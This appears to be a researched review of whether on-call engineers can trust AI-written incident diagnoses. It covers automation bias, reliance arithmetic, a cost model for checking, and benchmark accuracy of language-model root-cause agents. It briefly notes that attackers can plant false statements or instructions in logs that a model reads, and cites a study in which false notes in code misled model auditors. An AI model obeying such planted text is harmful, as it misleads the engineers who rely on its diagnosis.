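# Can on-call engineers trust AI-written diagnoses of system failures? The evidence on automation bias in incident triage

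## On-call triage, AI diagnoses and automation bias

On-call triage is the first stage of the response when a computer service fails. Companies that run such services keep an on-call engineer on duty around the clock. When an automatic alert arrives, the engineer judges how serious the problem is, forms a first hypothesis about the cause and decides who has to act. The word "triage" comes from the French *trier*, "to sort". *Triage in Software Engineering* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) traces it to military medicine, where doctors with too few resources sorted the wounded by urgency.

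Large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, increasingly write a diagnosis before the engineer has looked at anything. Amazon's cloud business sells an agent that investigates incidents on its own (AWS, 2026). In a survey by Grafana Labs (2026), a maker of monitoring software, 91% of practitioners endorsed AI for forecasting and for help with root cause analysis, the search for the fault behind the visible symptoms. This help raises concerns about automation bias, people's tendency to follow automated advice instead of finding and weighing the evidence themselves.

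### One incident, from alert to mitigation

In a hypothetical online shop, pressing "Pay" sets off a chain of calls. The checkout service calls a payment service to take the money, the payment service calls a fraud service for a risk score, and the fraud service looks up the customer's address in an address service that another team runs. At 14:02 an engineer on that team edits a configuration file and accidentally cuts the address service's connection limit from 200 to 20. Traffic is light, so nothing fails. At 14:09 the checkout team releases a new version of its code. At 14:11 traffic picks up, address lookups start to queue and payments time out. At 14:15 the checkout team's on-call engineer gets an alert that 6% of checkouts are failing, up from the usual 0.2%.

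That percentage is a metric, a number aggregated over a period of time. Metrics are one kind of telemetry, the data a running system emits about itself. Logs are another kind, made up of timestamped messages from a single component. Here they are hundreds of lines in which the checkout service records that the payment service did not answer. A trace follows one request through every service it touches. OpenTelemetry's *Observability primer*, a guide from an open-source telemetry project, calls each unit of work along the way a span. The trace of one failed checkout would have four nested spans, with nearly all the waiting in the innermost, the address lookup. The metric shows that something is wrong and the logs show that the payment service did not answer, but only the trace leads to the right team.

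*Automatic Root Cause Analysis via Large Language Models for Cloud Incidents* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2024), which describes Microsoft's practice, divides an incident into detection, triage, diagnosis and mitigation, though these stages overlap. *Effective Troubleshooting*, a chapter of Google's handbook for reliability engineers, advises engineers in a major outage to get the system working as well as it can before they look for the root cause, much as a pilot in an emergency flies the aeroplane before troubleshooting. In the shop, that could mean letting orders through without a fraud score for half an hour. Even this stopgap needs a rough diagnosis, because the engineer has to know the trouble lies somewhere behind the payment service.

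Google recommends diagnosing a failure by repeatedly forming and testing hypotheses, and suggests recent changes as a productive place to start. The most recent change to the shop's checkout is the 14:09 release, which did not cause the errors. The engineer rolls it back at 14:22 and opens a trace only after the errors continue. The trace leads to the address service, where the engineer finds the 14:02 edit. The other team restores the old limit, and the errors stop at 14:38. Time to mitigation, the time from detecting an incident to ending its effect on users, is 23 minutes.

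*Diviner* (Ghosh, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a recurring class of failure at Meta in which services suddenly rejected requests and processes kept dying. The cause could be a failing upstream service, test traffic, a software or configuration change, or a malformed kind of request, and each needed different evidence and a different remedy. If a change coincided with the errors, it was a more likely cause but not a proven one, and it became less likely if rolling it back didn't help. Most of the skill in diagnosing such failures is knowing which data to fetch next. *Exploring LLM-based Agents for Root Cause Analysis* (Roy, Bansal and colleagues, 2024) says that even a veteran software engineer may need several years on a team to diagnose its services well, which partly explains the appeal of automating the work.

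### How a model produces a diagnosis

*EviRCA* (2026) divides AI diagnosis into two broad families. In the older one, the model reads only text, such as the incident ticket and reports of past incidents, and suggests a likely category of cause. In the newer one, it queries the telemetry itself. Chen and colleagues' system, RCACopilot, fell somewhere between the two. Engineers wrote a fixed data-collection routine for each type of alert, and the model interpreted the results. Roy and colleagues let the model choose its own queries, in a loop of "thought", "action" and "observation" that could run up to 20 times. According to a survey of the field, *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), such agents are valuable because they turn ticket text into telemetry queries and query results into hypotheses, which otherwise takes up people's time.

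*ARGUS* (Senja, Razavi Zadegan and Leitner, 2026) describes a system of the newer kind that is small enough to follow from end to end. When an alert arrives in the team's chat channel, software retrieves up to three runbooks (written procedures for known alerts) that share keywords with the alert, up to three past incidents whose descriptions are similar enough in meaning, and notes on the relevant subsystem. The model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, receives this material and runs queries within a fixed budget, reading each result before choosing the next query. The software rejects a final report that lacks the minimum evidence required for that type of alert. The finished report appears as a reply under the alert, with a root cause, the evidence, recommended fixes and a confidence label.

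Each of these steps can go wrong, and the shop's incident gives an opening for every one.

Retrieval can give the model an outdated document. Chen and colleagues mention a Microsoft troubleshooting guide that lagged behind the dashboard it described, so engineers who followed it missed a new table of exceptions. A shop runbook written before the fraud service existed would send the model to the payment service's database. Past incidents can also mislead the model, because similar symptoms can have different causes. If a bad release caused checkout errors last spring, the old report will closely match the symptoms in today's alert but not their cause. Meta's system therefore uses past incidents only to suggest hypotheses, which the model must check against current data.

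The query loop can cover the wrong time range. Suppose its query returns all changes in the ten minutes before the alert, starting at 14:05. The result is accurate and includes the checkout release, but it omits the edit made at 14:02.

A subtler fault is to read a failed query as "no problem". Suppose a model queries the address service's logs without permission and receives no error lines. It would be wrong to then write that the address service shows no errors. Ghosh and colleagues let an empty result from a valid query count as evidence against a hypothesis, but only for the exact target and period of the query. They do not count a timeout, a refusal or a malformed request as evidence of anything. In ten staged faults, 7 of the 82 queries that ARGUS issued failed, all for reasons of access. The system recovered by other routes and listed the failures in its reports, but it did not list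 data that it could not query at all. One engineer told Senja and colleagues about a real incident in which ARGUS correctly reported that a software image would not load. A clean-up policy in the company's AWS account had deleted the image, but ARGUS had no connection to AWS, and nothing in the report showed that the explanation was incomplete.

An AI-written diagnosis can also mistake correlation for cause. If a release went out at 14:09 and errors began at 14:11, blaming the release sounds persuasive. People make this mistake too. Google's chapter describes a customer's application that slowed by nearly a factor of ten. A developer noticed that the slowdown coincided with a rise in one type of database call, usually a sign of poor indexing. The theory held until the engineers saw that requests for images, which never touched that database, had slowed down too. Much later they learned that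 a security scanner had created thousands of access-list entries, and that the application was checking every one of them on each request.

The last step is writing the report. One useful measure of a report is groundedness, the degree to which the evidence it cites supports its claims. Groundedness guards against invented claims, but a grounded report can still reach the wrong conclusion. For example, a report that wrongly blames the 14:09 release could cite a real release, a real rise in errors and real timeout messages. A confidence label may not help either. Because language models judge their own certainty poorly, ARGUS computes its label from the share of queries that succeeded, *R*, and the number of kinds of background document it found, *N*. The top label, "Very High", requires *R* = 1 and *N* of at least 2. The mistaken shop diagnosis, with five successful queries, one runbook and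 one similar incident, would get this label. In one of the ARGUS paper's own tests, on a staged fault, all 20 queries succeeded and the system found all three kinds of document. That means "Very High" under the rule, but the report's final correctness score was only "partially met".

### Misuse, disuse and automation bias

In 1997, long before language models, Parasuraman and Riley named three ways people mishandle automation. "Misuse" is relying on it too much, which leads to lapses in monitoring and biased decisions. "Disuse" is neglecting it, which they blamed mostly on false alarms. "Abuse" is designers and managers automating tasks without regard for how this affects the people left in charge.

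The term "automation bias" comes from aviation research in the same period. Skitka, in *Automation*, a report to NASA on work with Kathleen Mosier, distinguished two errors that result from it. A commission error is acting on automated advice without checking it against other available information, or despite that information. For example, an engineer might roll back a release because the AI diagnosis wrongly identified it as the cause. An omission error is missing a problem because the automation did not report it. If the diagnosis mentions only checkouts, the engineer may never notice that refunds are failing too. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, apply the term to current AI in much the same sense.

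An experiment in Skitka's report found that an automated aid improved people's overall performance but led to more errors when the aid failed. Eighty students tracked a target with a joystick, watched gauges and followed a map on a simulated flight display. Some also had an aid that announced events and recommended responses, and they knew that the aid could be wrong but the gauges could not. On six events the aid gave no alert, and students with the aid missed 2.44 of these on average, against 0.18 for students without it. On six others it gave an instruction that the instruments contradicted, and students followed it 3.92 times on average. Over all 100 events they still did better than the unaided group, with 88.7 correct responses against 83.7. They relied on the aid even though they underestimated it, guessing that it was right about 82% of the time when the true figure was 94%. The students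 had a simple task and the correct reading on the same screen, whereas an engineer checking a diagnosis usually has to go and look for the evidence.

### What an acceptance rate hides

Appropriate reliance means accepting correct advice and rejecting wrong advice. Overreliance is accepting wrong advice, and underreliance is rejecting correct advice. Suppose the shop's engineers receive 100 AI diagnoses in a year, of which 80 are correct, and they act on 80 of the 100. The share of correct diagnoses is invented; benchmark tests give a wide range of figures.

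| | Engineer accepts | Engineer rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Diagnosis right** | 64 (appropriate reliance) | 16 (underreliance) | 80 |
| **Diagnosis wrong** | 16 (overreliance) | 4 (appropriate reliance) | 20 |
| **Total** | 80 | 20 | 100 |

An 80% acceptance rate doesn't show that engineers trust a tool appropriately, even if the tool is right 80% of the time. These engineers accept four out of five diagnoses whether they are right or wrong, so their decisions don't help separate the two. Out of 100 diagnoses a year, they accept 16 wrong ones. A second team with the same tool and the same acceptance rate might accept 78 right diagnoses and only 2 wrong ones.

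The reason is a matter of arithmetic. Write *c* for the share of diagnoses that are right, *p* for the chance that an engineer accepts a right one and *q* for the chance that the engineer accepts a wrong one. The acceptance rate is then

*a* = *c* · *p* + (1 − *c*) · *q*.

Overreliance is *q*, the share of wrong diagnoses that engineers accept. The overall acceptance rate *a* doesn't determine it, because the same *a* can result from many combinations of *q* and *p*, the share of correct diagnoses accepted. If engineers accept 80% of diagnoses (*a*) and 80% are correct (*c*), they could have accepted anywhere from 0 to 20 wrong diagnoses in every 100. To find the actual number, someone has to check afterwards which diagnoses were wrong.

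Even the share of appropriate decisions can overstate how well people judge AI advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an experiment on AI advice outside incident response, the advice was right in 75% of trials. With one version of the interface, people followed right advice more often than with the other (77.4% against 67.8%) but overrode wrong advice less often (35.4% against 43.8%). They were more willing to follow advice but no better at telling good advice from bad. Because most of the advice was right, their share of appropriate decisions was still higher, at about 67% against 62%. Had the advice been right only half the time, the same behaviour would have produced a share of about 56% with either version.

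The table has another limit, because agreement with advice may not be reliance, as *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) points out. An engineer who already suspected the address service accepts nothing new from a diagnosis that names it. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) uses a stricter scheme that records each person's own judgment first and counts overreliance only when someone who was right switches to wrong advice. By this kind of measure, underreliance can be the larger problem. In the question-answering contests of *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams passed up correct AI help in 3.9% of the cases where it could have rescued them, and wrong AI advice misled them in 1.7% of the cases where they had started out right. Engineers seldom write down a first guess before opening the diagnosis during an outage, so data from live systems rarely allow this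 kind of count.

A diagnosis can be partly right. A report that correctly places a failure in the address service but wrongly attributes it to a disk fault still saves the engineer most of the search. For this reason, Ghosh and colleagues score whether a diagnosis identifies the exact cause separately from whether it gives a "useful direction".

### Three separate questions

Whether a diagnosis is correct, whether the engineer can tell, and whether the incident ends sooner are separate questions, and answering one does little to answer the others. AWS addresses the last when it advertises a cut in resolution time "from hours to minutes". In ARGUS, the system named the root cause of all ten staged faults, which is evidence about the accuracy of its diagnoses.

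In the shop example, a wrong diagnosis could shorten the incident even if nobody caught the mistake. Suppose the AI blames an overloaded payment service, and the engineer believes it and switches off fraud scoring to lighten the load. The errors stop because payments no longer wait for an address. Now suppose the AI correctly names the address service, but only at 14:35, when the engineer has already found the fault. The engineer can see that the diagnosis is right, but it saves no time. Even with a correct diagnosis, recovery can take a while. At Meta, some incidents end with a reverted change, while others require engineers to repair data or retrain a model, and a better diagnosis doesn't remove that work. The harm from a mistaken diagnosis also depends on the remedy it suggests. Rolling back the checkout release wastes a few minutes if the rollback is quick and harmless, but does more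 harm if it takes an hour or breaks something else.

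## Why a wrong diagnosis is hard to reject, and when checking pays

In *Dear researchers*, Hochstein (2026), a working reliability engineer, writes that AI tools sometimes find the problem and are sometimes far off, and that it is hard to tell from their output how much to trust them. He sees a diagnosis as one more ambiguous signal, on top of metrics, logs and user reports that may already contradict each other. Researchers have several explanations for why people give such a signal too much weight, and these explanations differ on when mistakes are likely.

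### Why people follow wrong advice

People tend to stay close to the first answer they meet and adjust too little as evidence comes in, an effect called anchoring. Engineers can get stuck on a poor first idea even without AI. Allspaw (2015), in *Trade-Offs Under Pressure*, studied an outage at an online marketplace. The engineers first looked for a recent software change that matched the symptoms. When they found none, they followed whichever explanation came to mind most easily, often because it resembled a recent incident or a memorably difficult one. Hochstein (2026), in *Lots of AI SRE, no AI incident management* (SRE stands for site reliability engineering), describes responders who latch on to one hypothesis and keep pursuing it although it leads nowhere. One defence is a colleague who asks how the team knows the problem isn't something else. That defence would weaken if the colleague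 had read the same AI diagnosis.

If anchoring is the main cause, a wrong diagnosis should do less harm when engineers form their own view first, and more when they are short of time. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) found some support for the second prediction among 28 pathology experts. The experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, then did so again two weeks later with an AI estimate. The AI's figure influenced their final answer almost as much as their own earlier one, and its influence grew under time pressure. Wrong advice overturned correct judgments at a rate of about 7%. Time pressure did not make these reversals more common, but it made the resulting errors larger. An important difference is that an engineer choosing between "bad release" and "connection limit" has no midpoint to settle on.

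Another explanation is divided attention. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) that people become complacent about automation when other tasks compete for their attention. If so, the shop's engineer is most likely to miss a wrong diagnosis while also answering the support team and writing a status update, even if the fault is simple. But competing tasks can't fully explain automation bias. Rosbach and colleagues note that researchers have also observed it in people with a single task, perhaps because the advice was hard to verify, and that studies disagree on whether time pressure increases reliance at all.

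People can also mistake fluent prose for a sign of correctness. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked people to estimate the chance that a model's answer was right from its explanation alone. Their estimates were too high, and longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. The models, which included GPT-3.5, are now old, and most participants were not experts in the subjects. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) used exam questions that participants could not solve. When the AI added an argument for its answer, acceptance of right answers rose from 61% to 75%. Palod and colleagues conclude that such explanations persuade people whether or not the answer is correct, but their figures imply a much smaller rise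 for wrong answers, from about 53% to 58%, which could be chance with 25 people per condition. Participants also could not check the answers, whereas an on-call engineer can check a diagnosis against the telemetry.

But the diagnosis may affect what the engineer opens. If a report wrongly blames the shop's 14:09 release but cites only true facts, an engineer who follows its links still has no reason to look at the address service. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) calls this kind of error "plausible but wrong".

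A false statement that a component is healthy may be especially hard to catch. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) had language models audit code for security flaws and gave them false notes about it. Telling the models that a missing safety check was present lowered their detection of real flaws by up to 19 percentage points. Telling them that an existing check was missing never significantly lowered accuracy, because they often looked for the check and found it. The study tested models, not people, but engineers may well behave similarly, because they have less reason to open a service's logs when told it is healthy than when told it is failing.

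Finally, people may miss errors because errors have become rare. If a tool is right 95% of the time and an engineer handles two incidents a week, a wrong diagnosis turns up about once every ten weeks. Every check in between confirms the AI's answer, so the effort seems wasted. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026), a simulation of many AI users, defines collective overreliance as people giving up checking and accepting the answers. Less checking can cancel out improvements in the tool. If a tool is right 80% of the time and engineers catch 80% of its errors, 4 of every 100 diagnoses are wrong and go unnoticed. If the tool improves to 95% but engineers then catch only 20% of its errors, the number is still 4 of every 100.

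### A simple model of the time at stake

In the simulation, each user can solve the problem alone, accept the AI's answer unchecked, or check it. A short calculation with invented inputs can illustrate how these options compare for an incident. The letters *p* and *c* have different meanings here than in the acceptance-rate formula above.

- *T* is the time an engineer needs to diagnose the incident without AI.
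- *v* is the time it takes to check an AI diagnosis.
- *p* is the chance that the diagnosis is right.
- *d* is the chance that the engineer catches a wrong one.
- *c* is the time lost by following a wrong one.

An engineer who checks always spends *v*. If the diagnosis is right, the search is over. If it is wrong, the engineer still has to diagnose the incident, which takes *T*, and loses a further *c* if the check missed the error. The expected time is therefore

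*v* + (1 − *p*) · [*T* + (1 − *d*) · *c*].

If *T* = 40 minutes, *v* = 5, *p* = 0.45 and *c* = 60, an engineer who catches half of the wrong diagnoses needs 43.5 minutes on average, compared with 40 when working alone. An engineer who catches 90% needs 30.3 minutes. The tool starts to save time when the engineer catches about 61% of wrong diagnoses (*d* ≈ 0.61). It can therefore slow down one engineer and speed up another, even if both take the same time unaided.

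Accepting every diagnosis unchecked takes (1 − *p*) · (*T* + *c*) on average. Subtracting one expression from the other shows that checking beats blind acceptance only when

*v* < (1 − *p*) · *d* · *c*.

The right-hand side is the average time that a check saves by catching errors. It depends as much on the time a wrong action wastes as on the tool's accuracy. With a tool that is right 95% of the time and an engineer who catches 80% of its errors, a check saves 2.4 minutes on average if a wrong action wastes an hour, which doesn't justify a five-minute check. If a wrong action wastes ten hours, the average saving rises to 24 minutes, so the same check is well worth making.

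| Situation (*T* = 40, *v* = 5) | Work alone | Accept unchecked | Check first |
|---|---|---|---|
| *p* = 0.45, *c* = 60, *d* = 0.5 | 40 min | 55 min | 43.5 min |
| *p* = 0.45, *c* = 60, *d* = 0.9 | 40 min | 55 min | 30.3 min |
| *p* = 0.95, *c* = 60, *d* = 0.8 | 40 min | 5 min | 7.6 min |
| *p* = 0.95, *c* = 600, *d* = 0.8 | 40 min | 32 min | 13 min |

Checking can also lead an engineer to reject a diagnosis that was right. If that happens with probability *r*, it adds *p* · *r* · *T* to the expected time, because the engineer then does the whole diagnosis by hand. The more often the tool is right, the more time this adds. In the third row of the table, rejecting one right diagnosis in ten adds 3.8 minutes. That is more than the 2.4 minutes the check saves, so checking would increase the expected time even if the check itself took no time.

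So far *d* has been a fixed number, but longer checks catch more errors. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, borrows a formula from the theory of searching for hidden targets. If it takes *κ* minutes on average to find an error that is there, then *d* = 1 − e^(−*v*/*κ*). With *κ* = 5, five minutes of checking catches 63% of errors and ten minutes catches 86%. For the tool that is right 45% of the time, the best check lasts a little over nine minutes and brings the expected total to 36.4 minutes, a saving of less than four minutes. If better links to the telemetry cut *κ* to 2, the lowest expected total falls to 29.6 minutes. This fits Fok and Weld's main claim that an explanation helps only to the extent that it lets a person verify the answer. Real checks may not follow this formula. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) assumes that early checks catch the obvious errors and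 that deeper ones, such as recomputing a result independently, take more and more effort.

The calculation also assumes that the AI is as likely to be right about hard incidents as about easy ones. Suppose instead that it is right about the 45% of incidents that would take 20 minutes by hand and wrong about the rest, which would take about 56. The average without the AI is still 40 minutes, but an engineer who catches 90% of its errors averages 39.3 minutes with it, so the AI saves less than one minute per incident instead of almost ten.

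More importantly, the formula ignores that engineers often end an incident before they understand it. Hochstein points out that responders undo recent changes or add capacity on much weaker evidence than they would accept when debugging. In an April 2026 outage at the social media company Bluesky, engineers restored service with a makeshift change to the local addresses its connections used, and found the true cause later. A faster diagnosis would not necessarily shorten an outage like that. The formula also leaves out partly right diagnoses and harm that can't be measured in minutes, such as lost data.

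### Can it be rational not to check?

In the third row of the table, accepting every diagnosis is the fastest policy. An engineer who does this accepts all the wrong diagnoses too, which is complete overreliance by the usual measure, but still saves time. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) argues formally that because solving a problem takes effort, someone who knows exactly how accurate the AI is may still do best to defer to it. Fok and Weld distinguish between judging reliance by its outcome and by its strategy. If a person is right 60% of the time and an AI 99.999% of the time, deferring is a good strategy even when the AI turns out to be wrong.

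Anchoring has a similar defence. *Deciding Fast and Slow* (2020) cites work that explains adjusting too little from an anchor as a reasonable way to save time by giving up accuracy. Rosbach and colleagues acknowledge that giving independent advice about half the weight is generally rational. Their pathologists gave the AI's advice slightly less than that, so the weight alone is weak evidence of bias.

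Accepting a wrong diagnosis does not prove poor judgment, as the objection says, but the objection depends on the engineer knowing *p* for the type of incident at hand, not only on average. In Lijo's example, a missed error wastes 600 minutes, and checking stops being worthwhile only when the AI is wrong less than 0.85% of the time. Showing with 95% confidence that the error rate is that low takes 352 checked outputs without a single error, or more than three years at two incidents a week. An engineer who guesses instead risks more by overestimating the AI's reliability than by underestimating it. With the same figures, a worker who believes the AI is ten times more reliable than it is appears to save about 12 minutes per task, but loses 33.5 once missed errors are counted. One who believes it is ten times less reliable than it is loses only about 7 minutes.

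Skipping the check on a diagnosis can be rational for the engineer even when it is bad for the company. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* accounts separately for what a worker gains and what the institution gains. An engineer woken at 3 a.m. saves five minutes by not checking, but customers and other teams may suffer most of the harm from a wrong action.

The effort of checking also doesn't explain why people would disregard evidence already in front of them. The students in Skitka's flight experiment often followed instructions that the gauges on the same screen contradicted. Looking at the gauges took some attention away from the tracking task, but far less effort than searching another team's logs.

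We can't distinguish rational reliance from bias by counting the errors people accept, even if we also measure how long they take. Lijo discusses a study in which consultants used AI on a task that it handled badly. They finished sooner than colleagues without AI and were 19 percentage points less likely to be right. Perhaps they trusted the AI too much, or perhaps they sensibly didn't check because little was at stake in an experiment.

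To distinguish rational reliance from automation bias, an experiment with on-call engineers would have to vary both the harm a wrong action would do and the accuracy of the AI, and tell participants the true accuracy. Rational engineers would check more as either the harm or the error rate rose, while biased engineers would adjust their checking too little. The experimenters would also need faults with known causes, a group without AI, and a record of which telemetry each engineer opened. In one condition, they could place the contradicting evidence beside the diagnosis, so that the effort of checking could not explain a mistake.

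They would also need each engineer's own diagnosis from before the AI's arrived. They could then measure reliance, which *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) defines as the chance that a person chooses the AI's answer when it differs from their own. But writing down a first diagnosis may weaken anchoring, so some participants should skip that step for comparison.

Lijo tried part of this design on an AI reviewer that checked AI-written briefs against company filings. When told the true error rate, the reviewer checked more as the rate rose, although it tended to check either everything or nothing. When told that errors were ten times rarer than they were, it checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief, and so let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, up from none. If engineers respond the same way, accurate error rates for each type of incident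 would help them more than general warnings to be careful.

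## How often models misdiagnose faults in benchmark tests

Benchmarks, which test models on incidents with known causes, give a first estimate of how often AI diagnoses are wrong. The testers usually create the fault themselves, for example by filling a disk, blocking a network port or giving a service a wrong setting, then compare the model's diagnosis with what they did. No engineer takes part in the diagnosis. The published share of correct diagnoses ranges from a few per cent to about three quarters, depending on the model, the faults and, to a surprising degree, what counts as a right answer.

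### Scores from 2025 to late 2026

Microsoft's *OpenRCA* (2025) contains 335 failures from three enterprise systems, with over 68 GB of telemetry. According to *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?* (2026), the model must find one or two root causes within a 30-minute window and give the component, reason and time of onset for each. Any mismatch scores zero. In January 2025 the best entry, an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, solved 11.34% of the cases. The *OpenRCA* page on LLM Stats, which tracks published scores, lists the later Claude Opus 4.6 at 34.9%.

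That scoring rule is harsh. In the online shop, a model could correctly name the address service and its bad connection limit but score zero because it dated the fault to 14:11, when the errors began, instead of 14:02. The engineer would still have everything needed for the repair.

Early scores on IBM's benchmark, ITBench, were similarly low. In 2025 IBM reported that AI agents resolved 13.8% of its reliability-engineering scenarios. *ITBench-AA* (2026), a joint project of IBM and Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, covers only diagnosis. Each of its 59 incidents is a recorded snapshot of a failing system on Kubernetes, software that runs services across many machines. The model has up to 100 turns to explore the snapshot with shell commands. In one incident, users see failures at the shop front of a demonstration site. The alerts give the time window, traces and logs narrow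 the failure to front-end traffic, and the configuration files contain a network policy that blocks all the front end's ports. The correct answer is the name of that policy.

A model that misses any root cause in an incident scores zero for it. If it finds them all, its score is the share of items on its list that are root causes. In the shop example, naming only the connection-limit edit would score 1, naming it along with the checkout release, which was not a cause, would score 0.5, and naming only the release would score 0. Claude Opus 4.7 led with 47% in May 2026. On the newer leaderboard, Artificial Analysis' *ITBench-AA Benchmark*, GPT-5.6 Sol has 56.2%, Step 5 Preview 55.6% and Gemini 3.8 Flash 52.5%. Because wrong items lower the score even when a model finds every cause, GPT-5.6 Sol must have named every cause in at least 56.2% of its runs. IBM's 13.8% counted resolved scenarios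 under different rules, so comparing it with these scores does not measure progress.

A model given only a snapshot can't do part of the job, which is to change something and watch how the system responds. In *SREGym*, Clark, Su and colleagues (2026) therefore broke running systems in 90 ways and let agents diagnose and repair them. In half the runs they added noise, such as unrelated processes that crashed and recovered by themselves. A language model graded each diagnosis by answering nine yes-or-no questions about the fault's location, details and extent. Its verdicts matched a human expert's in 95% of a sample of 100. The table gives the results, and its last two columns cover only the runs without noise.

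| Agent and model | Right diagnosis, no noise | Right diagnosis, noise | Repair succeeds after right diagnosis | Repair succeeds after wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.6% | 62.6% | 83.6% | 54.1% |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 70.0% | 59.3% | 76.2% | 34.6% |
| Stratus, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 61.5% | 51.5% | 89.2% | 61.5% |
| Stratus, Kimi K2.5 | 40.4% | 38.1% | 67.9% | 21.7% |

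Noise lowered the share of correct diagnoses by about ten percentage points for three of the four agents. The type of fault mattered more. On 13 problems with fault types missing from earlier benchmarks, such as disk errors and self-sustaining overloads, Claude Code's share of correct diagnoses without noise fell to 38.5% and Codex's to 25.6%.

The table's last column covers cases like that of the shop engineer who acts on a wrong diagnosis, switches off fraud scoring and ends the incident anyway. About one in five of Claude Code's successful repairs followed a wrong diagnosis. Sometimes an agent applied a standard remedy for a familiar symptom without identifying the cause. In other runs, it found that the failure persisted and formed a new hypothesis. Stratus with Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 3.82 repair attempts after a wrong diagnosis, compared with 1.88 after a correct one. Extra attempts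 do little harm on a test system, but any of them could damage a live one.

These scores may not carry over to a particular company. In *Pooled Leaderboards Hide System-Specific Winners*, Hu, Liu and Fu (2026) audited three families of benchmarks covering 11 subsystems, and they warn engineers against reading the overall winner as a recommendation for their own system. Benchmarks also contain a different mix of faults from production, so none of these figures is an estimate of accuracy in production. Agents are not close to solving the newer benchmarks. *Incident-Arena* (2026), a set of 20 tasks written by people, also reports significant room for agents to improve.

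### How a diagnosis goes wrong

A low score could mean that a model reasons badly, or only that it has too much data to sort through. In *Stalled, Biased, and Confused*, Riddell, Riddell and colleagues (2026) tried to isolate the reasoning by processing the data in advance. Their software reduced the telemetry to a list of alerts and gave the model a map of the system, showing which services call each other and which machines they run on. The model then returned three ranked hypotheses, each with a component, a type of fault and a path by which the fault could have led to the alerts.

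The study tested six models with between 3 and 104 billion parameters. All were open-weight, so a company can run them on its own machines. In some runs the model had to answer at once. In others it investigated step by step, or wrote a plan and then carried it out. The tests used about 300 faults from two systems, with many variations of the input, for a total of 48,000 runs and 228 days of computing.

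The best model, Qwen 3 with 32 billion parameters, ranked the right component and fault type first in at most 31% of runs on the easier system and 3.5% on the harder one. The right answer was among its three hypotheses in at most 36% and 9% of runs, compared with 6% and 0.4% for random guesses. Investigating first did not reliably help. The model scored the 36% when it answered immediately, and the smallest model found the faulty component less often than chance when it had to plan. The models focused on the calls between services and neglected other links, such as which machine a service ran on. Removing the trace alerts often improved the results, although the shop's engineer needed a trace to find the right team.

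To see where the reasoning failed, Riddell and colleagues drew up 16 types of failure and had GPT-5 look for them in 3,073 records of the models' work. They sort the types into three groups:

- **General faults of argument.** The model invents evidence, relies on evidence too weak for its claim, asserts a cause without any supporting link or puts the cause after the effect. It may also settle on one hypothesis too early, commit a logical fallacy or contradict itself.
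- **Faults of diagnosis.** The model misreads a metric, blames the component that reported a problem, blames one copy of a service when all copies look alike, or picks its evidence arbitrarily.
- **Faults of procedure.** The model keeps a claim after a query has refuted it, treats an imagined query result as real, speculates when it could look, repeats itself without progress or gets its arithmetic wrong.

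The average record contained about five of these failures. According to the University of Waterloo's *LLM reasoning failures in cloud root cause analysis*, a summary by the same team, invented evidence and insufficient evidence were the most common. Settling too early, stalling, choosing evidence arbitrarily and keeping refuted claims were the clearest signs of a wrong answer. When one of these four was present, the share of right answers was at least 15 percentage points lower. Hard incidents may cause both the bad reasoning and the wrong answers, so this gap doesn't prove that preventing the failures would make diagnoses more accurate.

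In one of their examples, a system's memory use and disk activity become abnormal at 12:15. At 12:20 a log records the start of a background save, in which a database copies its contents from memory to disk. The model attributes the anomalies to the save. Comparing the two timestamps is enough to reject this diagnosis, because the save started five minutes after the anomalies. The real cause must have begun at or before 12:15. The mistake can look ordinary because the log line and the anomalies are both real, and a background save does use memory and disk.

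In another example, a web service logs that an error occurred in a service further down the chain, but the model names the web service as the cause. The equivalent mistake in the shop's incident would be naming the payment service as the cause of timeouts it only passed on.

These six models are weak by the standards of late 2026, but some of their habits persist in stronger ones. Clark and colleagues found that every agent they tested pursued the first plausible anomaly it met, even when that anomaly was noise. In several runs, an agent found evidence of the real fault but dismissed it because it was unrelated to the noise. *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?* reports similar behavior in OpenRCA's own agent, which often left files unopened and tended to choose the first anomaly it detected. Stratus and Claude Code misdiagnosed intermittent disk errors in every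 run. Both blamed the application's error handling, and neither proposed examining the disk.

Longer searches don't solve this. In the ITBench-AA results of May 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview averaged 83 turns per incident and scored 30%, while GPT-5.5 averaged 31 turns and scored 46%. Models that searched longer tended to add healthy components to their list of causes, or the tool that the testers had used to inject the fault. A model could also blame a healthy component in a real outage, though it could hardly blame a fault-injection tool there.

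Models can make reasoning errors, but outsiders can also mislead them by planting false statements or instructions in text that ends up in the logs.

### Correct, grounded or willing to answer "unknown"

Benchmarks that score only the final answer count a lucky guess as a success. In *OpenRCA 2.0*, Fang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried to detect such guesses by comparing the model's explanation with the path each fault took through the system. They knew which fault they had injected into each of 500 incidents, so they could trace its effects forward, service by service, to the symptom users saw.

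On average, 11 frontier models identified exactly the right set of causes in 20.7% of incidents. They named at least one faulty service in 76.0% and connected that service to the symptom by a verified path in 61.5%. Their accuracy therefore looks poor or fairly good depending on how a correct diagnosis is defined. In about 15% of incidents, a model named a faulty service without a valid explanation of how it caused the problem.

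*DataTrace* (2026), a benchmark for faults in data pipelines, calls such an answer a "lucky guess". *Cloud-OpsBench* (2026) also gives separate scores for the evidence an agent collected and the component it named.

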